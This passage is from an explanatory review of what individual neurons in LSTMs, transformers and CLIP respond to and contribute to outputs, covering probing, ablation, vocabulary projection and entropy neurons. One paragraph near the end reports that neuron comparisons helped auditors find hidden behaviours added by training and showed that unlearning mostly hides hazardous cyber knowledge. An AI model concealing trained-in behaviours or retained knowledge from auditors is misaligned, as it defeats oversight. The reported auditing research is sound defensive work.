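The network also has other ways to get agreement right. Removing any single unit did no harm on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Ten other units in the second layer also represent number, but only that of the most recent noun, so "cars" overwrites "boy". Removing those ten together hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. These units are somewhere between a detector and a long-range tracking cell, since each holds a value only until the next noun. When the full network chose the wrong verb, the two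 long-range units were nearly always right, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units had outweighed them.

### Ranking neurons by a classifier's weights

Zeroing one unit at a time works for a network of 1,300 units, but it misses information that several units share. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) instead ranked neurons with a linear classifier. They ran LSTM language models and translation models on sentences whose words were labelled, for example as "verb" or "month", and trained the classifier to predict each word's label from the neurons' activations. A neuron ranks high for a label if its weight for that label is large, whether positive or negative.

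The ranking depends on how the classifier's training penalizes large weights. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. If one neuron is slightly better, it therefore tends to get all the weight. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, which gives 1 for a single neuron and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for an even split, so the weight spreads out. Sajjad and colleagues point out that the sentiment study used L1 and Lakretz and colleagues used L2, while Dalvi and colleagues combined the two in an elastic net. The L1 penalty may have made it seem that the sentiment neuron had no rivals, though it doesn't affect how accurate that neuron is on its own.

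To measure how localized a property is, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons together made up 25% of the total weight for its label. In the translation models, months of the year needed only a couple, and question adverbs such as "where" needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and names of places needed several dozen. In general, closed classes, which have a short, fixed list of members, were localized, while open classes were distributed.

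Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. One responded to the names of months, though "presidential" was also among its top ten words. Another tracked position in the sentence, with its activation rising from strongly negative at the start to strongly positive at the end.

Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that much of what the classifier learned was to recognize individual words. A dozen months are easier to recognize with a couple of neurons than thousands of nouns. For English parts of speech, the classifier on the language model's activations was 92.9% accurate, but giving every word its most frequent tag, with no network, scores 91.6%.

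The check on the rankings has a similar weakness. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained the English classifier on only the top tenth of the language model's neurons, it reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the bottom tenth. In the translation model the gap was much smaller, 89.1% to 80.6%, so even the lowest-ranked neurons held much information. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues later found, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), that 100 neurons picked at random from BERT's layers gave 92% accuracy on parts of speech, while the best method's 100 gave 98%. (These neurons are coordinates of layer outputs, not MLP neurons.) High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right neurons. Sparse probing, a later variant for transformers, limits the classifier to a few neurons from the start.

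A high rank from the classifier also doesn't make a neuron important to the model. Zeroing neurons in order of rank hurt translation less than zeroing the neurons that Dalvi and colleagues had matched across separately trained translation models.

### How many cells were readable

Karpathy and colleagues report "multiple" interpretable cells but give no count. In his blog post, Karpathy puts the share at about 5%, or about 26 cells in a layer of 512, and says he could not interpret what a large portion of the rest did. He does not say what makes a cell interpretable. He shows examples he found interesting, and he calls many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because most of the state is distributed over many cells.

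Choosing examples by eye favours cells with a simple on-off pattern over a stretch of text. Sajjad and colleagues add that the method can't find groups of neurons that work together and is poorly suited to neurons whose role changes with the context. Lakretz and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using ablation to choose units, but only one of their syntax units had a pattern they could easily interpret.

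Raters who judged every unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet could interpret 76% of them, but the 5% is one researcher's estimate from looking at coloured text. The difference between the two figures is therefore weak evidence that cells in language networks were harder to interpret.

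## What neurons in transformer language models respond to

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer does not carry a state from one token to the next. It computes each neuron's activation anew for every token, using information that attention brings in from earlier tokens, and this can keep a neuron active throughout a passage of French. Large transformers have hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, so researchers have mostly sorted them with automatic tests instead of reading text coloured by activation.

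### Dead neurons, token detectors and position neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis sorted the neurons of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which often outputs exactly zero, so they recorded only whether each neuron's output was zero.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text and code. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, though some may respond to inputs too rare to appear in that sample. Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the layers, and larger models had more of them. The 350-million-parameter model had none, which may be because it applies normalization after each block, while the other models apply it before.

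Some of the neurons that did fire detected particular tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that any of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. One in layer 10 of the largest model fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". That model has 5,351 token detectors, which is few given that a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. The detectors in any one layer cover no more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer mostly covers new ones, and together the layers cover over 10,000. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens. More than 80% of the token detectors also write a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them, which helps remove the current word as the model predicts the next one.

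Other neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues looked for them by measuring the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position, or how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. They used a cut-off of 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second would score 0.69, while one that fires 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second would just pass. Position therefore need not be the main influence on a neuron that passes.

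The clearest position neurons are ten in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model. Each fires only in several bands of positions, whether the text is an encyclopedia article, a maths problem or code. The bands are offset so that together the ten neurons cover every position. The largest models had no banded neurons. In a separate experiment, a small model trained without explicit information about position still developed position neurons, but not banded ones. When the model was trained with that information, bands appeared after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000.

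### Families of neurons in GPT-2

For their GPT-2 study, Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained copies of the model. The medium-sized GPT-2 had 1,253 of these, or 1.3% of its neurons. The researchers inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token yes or no for a property such as "contains a digit".

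A test's score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the token labels explain. Suppose 10% of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 2 on those tokens and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.04 within each group. The difference between the group averages adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36, so the total variance is 0.40 and the label explains 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of it.

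| Responds to | Example | Usual layers (from 0) | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | A particular word or part of a word | 0–1 | Most common family, no total |
| One letter | Strongest on the letter alone, weaker on tokens that begin with it | As above | Neurons for 18 of the 26 letters |
| The previous token | Fires when the previous token contains a comma | 4–6 | 26 examples |
| Position | Activation changes with distance from the start | 0–2 | Over 20 examples |
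| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth | Over 25 examples |
| Topic | Places in Canada, or medical text | Not given | Over 30 examples |

Most of these numbers count only published examples. Topics are also harder to label automatically than letters or commas, so the tests probably missed many topic neurons. The sample contained only neurons that recur across models, so it doesn't show what proportion of all GPT-2 neurons would fit one of these families.

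Several neurons often respond to nearly the same thing. The researchers found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and many tokens have more than one neuron that responds to them.

### Sparse probing and the French neuron

Sparse probing works in the other direction, starting with a property and searching for neurons that respond to it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used it to look for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons from a layer. The procedure has four steps:

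1. Run the model on examples with and without the property, and record the layer's activations.
2. Choose k neurons. The fastest way is to take those whose average activation differs most between the two groups. For small k, an exact search can find the best set.
3. Train the classifier on those k neurons alone.
4. Score it on new examples, and repeat with other values of k, from 256 down to 1.

The score combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than the property, or to several things. One neuron in the largest model fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions.

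If a probe needs only one neuron (k = 1), that neuron carries the property. If the score keeps rising with k, the model may spread the property across neurons that each respond to many things, as the researchers found for word pairs such as "social security". Or the property may be a collection of narrower ones. The researchers found neurons for particular sports, so a probe for athletes in general might need several of them. These neurons generally responded to any text about the sport as well as to players' names, though the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. Detecting false statements with 90% accuracy took about 1,024 neurons, and the researchers think that even this probe was detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood.

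The best-known result of this work is a single neuron that distinguishes French from other languages. The researchers found it by averaging each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament in nine languages. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could also have a high average on French passages, so they then recorded the neuron's activation on every token. It fired almost only in French text, and the exceptions were French names and other words closely linked to France. A similar neuron for the programming language Go fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many languages use that word.

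They also fixed the French neuron at zero for every token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction error on French passages by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

These results are good evidence that the neuron is specific to French and that the small model depends on it, but weaker evidence that it responds only to French. The passages all came from parliamentary proceedings, and a second meaning that is rare enough would not show up in averages. For example, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 in the probe, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random non-title tokens that they hardly affected the score.

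### Neurons for particular languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for all the neurons tied to a language instead of the single best one. They ran several models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and recorded how often each neuron fired. They then divided a neuron's firing rates by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

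entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share for language k. The entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the total. Four invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | French | English | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 3% | 0.79 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| D | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |

For neuron A, the shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Neuron D has the same shares and therefore the same entropy, even though it almost never fires. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To exclude neurons like D, they also required each neuron to fire often in at least one language, which for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

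This gave about 23,000 neurons in that model. Each language had between 4,980 and 6,154, except English, which had 836. The counts add up to more than 23,000 because some neurons belong to several languages. The Chinese and Japanese sets, for example, shared about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as language-specific if its entropy is low enough.

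LLaMA-2 has gated neurons, and Tang and colleagues counted a neuron as firing whenever its gate was positive. They ignored the second term, which is multiplied by the gate, so the entropy describes only part of what the neuron computes.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers set each language's group to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
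|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language got worse most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. But French answers were almost as bad without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones, so "language-specific" is too strong a description of those two groups. Raising the neurons to their usual level for a language had the opposite effect, increasing the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

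Some of the neurons may be tied more to writing systems than to languages. Without its neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mix of Traditional characters and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy measure, states a similar conclusion in its title.

The method works less well for programming languages, which share many keywords and symbols. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#, which are close to other languages. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) set the neurons chosen by the entropy method to zero in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then had the model write programs, with three attempts at each problem. Removing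 the "Java" neurons raised the share of Java problems solved from 49.4% to 51.5%. Removing the "Python" neurons lowered the Python score from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered the JavaScript score more, from 40.9% to 26.0%.

Instead of using firing rates, Yin and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the error's gradient with respect to that activation. The gradient measures how much the prediction error would change if the activation changed slightly, so neurons that affect the output score higher. They assigned a neuron to a language only if its score there was at least 1.5 times its score in any other. Removing the 315 Go neurons lowered the model's Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% and its Python score by only about two points, while removing 315 random neurons barely affected the Go score. The Python and JavaScript neurons were harder to separate.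 Without its 4,656 Python neurons, the model solved 7.9% of the Python problems and 9.2% of the JavaScript ones. Yin and colleagues also included units from attention blocks, so not all of these are MLP neurons.

### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

A probe may be able to predict a property from a neuron's activation even if the model never uses that neuron for that property. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined this problem in multilingual versions of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, so their figures don't apply to MLP neurons, but their argument applies to any probe.

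They compared three ways of ranking neurons by how much each neuron reveals about a grammatical property such as tense or gender. The first, from Dalvi and colleagues, uses the weights of a classifier. The second, the Gaussian method, assumes that activations follow a bell curve and adds the most informative neuron at each step. The third, which they call Probeless, needs no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between values of the property, such as masculine and feminine.

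Researchers usually check a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top ones, but the result also depends on how good the classifier is. Antverg and Belinkov paired every ranking with two classifiers, for 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian classifier was often more accurate, partly because it memorized which words had which label.

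To find out which neurons the model uses, they changed activations and looked at which word the model then predicted. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the output. Pushing each neuron towards its average for the other value of the property was more effective. When they did this to the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of predictions were the original word in the other gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never had that effect.

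Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings when they were evaluated with a classifier, but it was the best at finding neurons that changed the output in the intended way. For number (singular or plural) in the last layer for Spanish, it changed 40% of predictions correctly with 80 neurons, compared with 23% for the classifier-weight ranking with 150. So a neuron that is useful to a probe is not necessarily one the model uses. However, the experiment shifted the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its two averages, which may be well outside its normal range. The results are therefore better evidence that these neurons can change the output than of what they do in ordinary text.

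Sparse probing avoids part of the problem, because a classifier with one or two inputs can memorize little and an exact search removes doubts about the ranking. But it still shows only what a probe can read. The French neuron also passed an ablation test, at least in the small model. Other neurons distinguished people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive, but Gurnee and colleagues found that removing any one of them had very little effect when the model was asked about those facts. The model may have computed those facts elsewhere, or other neurons may carry the same information.

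Fan and colleagues later compared more ranking methods, six in all. They scored each method by how far it agreed with the others on the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for a concept, not by the effect on the output. On BERT, Probeless scored highest, at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed closely by the elastic-net method at 0.51. The Gaussian method scored 0.17 and a random ranking 0.02. The agreement between Probeless and elastic net is reassuring because they work differently. But methods can also agree because they share a bias, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. A new method that found different but important neurons would also get a low score. Changing the activations is still the more direct test of whether the model uses a neuron.

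### Depth, compared with image networks

The early layers of both kinds of model respond to small, local patterns. In image classifiers these are edges, colours and textures, and in language models they are tokens and short sequences. The sparse-probing study compares neurons that combine word pieces into words with the early filters of vision models. In Pythia, neurons that respond to whole contexts, such as French text or Go code, were mostly in the middle layers. This is somewhat like the order in image classifiers, where object detectors come after texture detectors.

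Language models and image classifiers are less alike in their later layers. A classifier ends with a category, whereas a language model has to turn its result back into tokens. In LLaMA-2, language-specific neurons were concentrated near both ends of the network, with about 7,000 in the second layer, around 100 in each of layers 5 to 47 and over 1,000 in each of the last four. The image-generating network that Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied also had most of its object units in the middle layers. That is only one network, but it suggests that the difference may depend more on whether a model generates or classifies than on whether it works with text or images.

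This comparison covers only general patterns because the studies measured neurons differently. People judged every unit in AlexNet's convolutional layers, while the GPT-2 families come from a selected 1.3% of neurons. The closest to a common measure is intersection over union, which Fan and colleagues adapted to text by comparing the tokens that strongly activate a neuron with the tokens that carry a label. They used it to rank the coordinates of BERT's layer outputs rather than to count how many neurons match a concept, so their work has no figure comparable to AlexNet's.

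Some types of language neuron have at least a loose counterpart in image networks. A neuron for French or medical text loosely resembles a scene unit, because both respond to the setting as a whole. Dead neurons result from ReLU, which many image classifiers also use, so they are not specific to text. Position neurons are harder to match, because OPT gives each token explicit information about its place in the text, whereas a convolutional channel applies the same weights everywhere in the image and receives no explicit position information.

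## What a neuron adds to the model's output

A transformer neuron's reading vectors determine when it fires and its output vector determines what it adds to the residual stream, but training does not require the two to match. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by these inputs but only one if judged by its output, because it adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

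Gerstner and Schütze note that most studies look at only a neuron's input or only its output. The cosine between w_in and w_out relates the two. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A neuron with a strongly negative cosine partly removes the direction that activated it. For example, if w_in reads a direction and w_out is −0.5 times that direction, a neuron that finds 5 units of it in the residual stream removes about 2.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the neurons that fire very often in GPT-2 and a small Pythia model have strongly negative cosines. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers, and the researchers do not fully understand why. Gerstner and Schütze report a similar relationship in the gated model OLMo-7B, where neurons with more opposed vectors have a positive gate more often.

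In a gated neuron, though, a reading vector opposed to the output vector does not always mean that the neuron erases what it reads. Both reading vectors of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B are opposed to its output vector, but the neuron adds more of "again" when the stream already favours "again", because the two terms it multiplies are both negative and their product is positive. The cosines alone would suggest that it removes "again".

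### MLP layers as key-value memories

In an influential 2021 account, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's MLP layers work as key-value memories. In this view, a neuron's input vector is a key, which the layer compares with the residual stream, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. The layer returns a mixture of values, each weighted by its neuron's activation, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns one value for an exact match. Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them from the text it is processing. The MLP's keys and values stay fixed after training, so they can store regularities from the training data.

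Geva and colleagues supported this by reading the passages that most strongly activated individual keys and finding recognizable patterns in them. In the upper layers, the values tended to favour tokens likely to follow those patterns. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) summarizes the follow-up work from 2022 as showing that each output vector acts as an update that promotes a small set of related tokens.

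### Comparing output weights with the vocabulary

The evidence about values depends on vocabulary projection, which compares a neuron's output vector with the vector the model uses to score each token. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and a neuron's output vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. With four invented tokens, the comparison looks like this:

| Token | Token vector | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
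|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| "Tuesday" | (0, 2) | 8 | 0.80 |
| "the" | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| "cheese" | (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.96 |

The dot product is how much the neuron adds to the token's score per unit of activation, ignoring the final normalization and any effect through later layers. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron adds 12 to the score of "Monday" and subtracts 12 from the score of "cheese". The cosine divides out the lengths of the vectors, so it measures only how closely their directions match. "Tuesday" gets a third of the boost that "Monday" gets, mainly because its vector is shorter.

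A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many to read through for every neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore summarized each neuron's effects with three statistics: their variance, their skew, and their kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate. To get the kurtosis, one subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, raises the result to the fourth power and averages. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Four invented neurons, each acting on a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, show what the statistics pick out:

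| Type | Effect on token scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 on 10 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear role | Spread in a narrow bell curve around 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

Gurnee and colleagues found all of the first three types in GPT-2. One prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. One partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Nearly all later-layer neurons with close counterparts in other copies of GPT-2 belonged to one of these types.

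Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons suddenly become much more common at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which could have produced this pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the results were largely the same. This is evidence against the simplest version of the 2022 account, in which MLP layers build up a prediction by promoting concepts, because late layers also do a lot of suppression.

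A suppression neuron can look like a prediction neuron to someone who sees only its activations. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. They also suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons for years, each with its own errors, together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them would. This explanation fits the firing patterns, but the researchers did not test it by removing the neurons.

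### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a large effect that barely shows up in vocabulary projection. GPT-2's training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with large weights to be useful enough to offset the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest weights fire on the marker at the start of a text. But the neuron with the 15th-largest weights, in the last layer, had an effect that varied less across token scores than that of any other neuron in the model. Because a neuron in the last layer can affect only the final prediction, this one seemed to do almost nothing.

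A neuron can affect the model's output through the final normalization, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving the mean aside, suppose a neuron adds a vector √3 times as long as the stream's existing vector, at right angles to it and to every token's vector. By Pythagoras, the stream's vector becomes √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long. Normalization brings it back to its standard length, which halves the part that determines the token scores.

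If the neuron changes three tokens' scores from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities change from 87%, 12% and 2% to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83, so Gurnee and colleagues call this neuron an entropy neuron.

To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the entropy neuron's activation greatly increased the number that normalization divides by. It also raised the entropy of the prediction but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the model more confident. The smaller GPT-2 has an even more striking pair. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) later found entropy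 neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported that these neurons write in directions that the token vectors barely use.

The intervention shows that raising the neuron's activation can make GPT-2's predictions less confident, but not that this is the neuron's role in ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation made the prediction more confident instead, and Gurnee and colleagues think the full mechanism may be more complicated.

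### Neurons that switch attention heads off

A neuron can also act through a later attention head, one of the units in an attention block that copy information between positions. A head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it attends to. In GPT-2, heads often put nearly all of this weight on the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the text. In the median head, this marker contributes a vector 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

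Attending to the marker therefore works as an off switch. Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.2 and shares the other 0.8 among the words. If a neuron raises the marker's weight to 0.9, the words share only 0.1, so their contribution falls to an eighth, in the same proportions as before.

To find neurons that might do this, Gurnee and colleagues calculated from the weights how much each neuron's output vector would raise a given head's attention to the marker. They then took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's positive activations from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. They give five more examples, including neurons that turn heads on, but they do not estimate how many neurons have this role.

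### Several directions in one output vector

A neuron whose projection has low kurtosis may have no clear role, or it may mix several. Avrahamy and colleagues think it mixes several, and they try to separate them. They start from evidence that high kurtosis goes with a single meaning. Other researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one coherent concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than the kurtosis of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

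Their method, ROTATE, uses only the model's weights and does not run any text through the model:

1. Take one of a neuron's weight vectors and rotate it to raise the kurtosis of its vocabulary projection, with a penalty for moving far from the original direction.
2. Keep the result as a "vocabulary channel", and note which tokens it affects most.
3. Hide those tokens, so that the next search has to find something else.
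4. Repeat, 50 times in these experiments.

They applied this to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of Gemma-2-2B-it. To check the channels from a neuron's gate vector, they had a language model describe each one, then write 40 passages that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if a statistical test showed that the fitting passages activated the neuron more strongly than the others. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer. Sparse autoencoder features aligned with the same weights passed 33% to 49% of the time, and a random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time.

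Channels from the weights thus predict a neuron's behaviour better than sparse-autoencoder features do, though more than four in ten channels failed the test in three of the four layers. Removing one channel from w_out selectively weakened the neuron's promotion of the matching concept. For example, if w_out is (3, 4) and the channel is (1, 0), removing the channel leaves (0, 4).

These results do not mean that a neuron has 50 meanings, because the number of channels is a setting and the search favors any nearby direction that strongly affects a few tokens. A neuron's input and output sides also combine their channels differently. A neuron can fire because the input matches only one channel of its gate vector, but whenever it fires, it adds every channel of its single output vector in the same proportions.

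### Allowing for the later layers

Plain vocabulary projection compares a neuron's output vector with the tokens as if no layers came in between. This may be badly wrong for a neuron in the middle of the network, because its output affects what later layers compute. Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead interpret output vectors with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

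Elie's *J-space, open models* explains how to measure a layer's typical influence on the output. One nudges the residual stream at that layer while the model processes a text, then records how the stream at the final layer changes. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix, J. To read a neuron, one multiplies its output vector by J and compares the result with the token vectors as before. Suppose a neuron writes (1, 0) and the vector for "John" is (0, 1). The plain projection gives 0. If J turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives 0.9, because later layers usually turn the neuron's output into a push towards "John". Since J is an average, it can miss effects that occur only in certain contexts, and it depends on the texts used to compute it.

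Shone and Dunlap used this tool to re-examine three reasons many researchers had given up on using neurons to understand language models. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off and moving neuron outputs to other layers.

The first objection is that a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap do not dispute this, but they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron fits this finding, but it also shows that the result depends on what counts as one concept. A password cracker and a Gospel writer share a name and little else, and a method that reads outputs as tokens counts them as one concept. That way of counting is right for explaining why the model writes "John", but not for using the neuron to detect passages about the Bible.

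A gated neuron's positive and negative activations may have separate roles. The "John" neuron has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it adds its output vector, w_out, with the sign reversed. It therefore promotes the tokens that w_out itself suppresses, which someone who looked only at the tokens w_out promotes would miss.

The second objection is that a model seems to represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests this directly, because the same vector should have a different effect if that layer uses different coordinates. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Some consistency is expected because all layers add to one residual stream, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

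The third objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Here they largely confirmed the earlier observation, because it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Spreading a fact over many neurons therefore makes it harder to remove, but not necessarily harder to read. (Earlier work on "knowledge neurons" had looked for facts in much smaller groups.)

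All three findings are about what neurons add to the model's output, so they do not contradict the evidence that neurons fire on mixed inputs. They suggest that neurons seem mixed partly because researchers describe them only by their inputs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study, tests whether output readings are useful in practice. It describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, since the neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The output vectors of these neurons steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers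 trained on labelled examples. This difference between steering and detection makes sense if a neuron's output is cleaner than its input, because steering uses only the output vector while detection depends on when the neuron fires.

Researchers compared each neuron before and after further training. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had added. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the comparison suggested that most of the training methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

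### A substitute for the vocabulary in CLIP

The classic image classifiers have no vocabulary to compare a channel's output with. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, makes a similar comparison possible. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings the vector for an image close to the vector for its caption. Any word or phrase can therefore be used as a token is in vocabulary projection. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a version that encodes images with a transformer, so its neurons are MLP coordinates, like those of GPT-2, rather than channels.

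The usual methods for measuring what a neuron adds to the output work poorly on the image encoder. The encoder cuts an image into patches, processes a vector for each, and takes its output from one extra position called the class token. What an MLP layer adds directly to that output is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little about what the neurons do. Switching neurons off reveals little more, because many neurons encode the same concept and the remaining ones compensate.

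Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured a neuron's second-order effect, which is what reaches the output through the attention heads in later layers. For one head and one patch, it is

(activation at the patch × attention from the class token to the patch) × fixed vector,

and the total is the sum over all patches and later heads. The fixed vector is the neuron's output vector after it has passed through the head's weights and the final projection. If a neuron's activation is 2 on a patch showing a wheel and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 copies of the fixed vector through that head.

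To see how much these effects matter, the researchers replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages and measured how well CLIP then classified ImageNet photographs. In a 12-layer model, layers 8 to 10 mattered most. Each neuron mattered for under 2% of images. Replacing its effect with the average on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered accuracy considerably, while doing so on all the other images changed accuracy very little.

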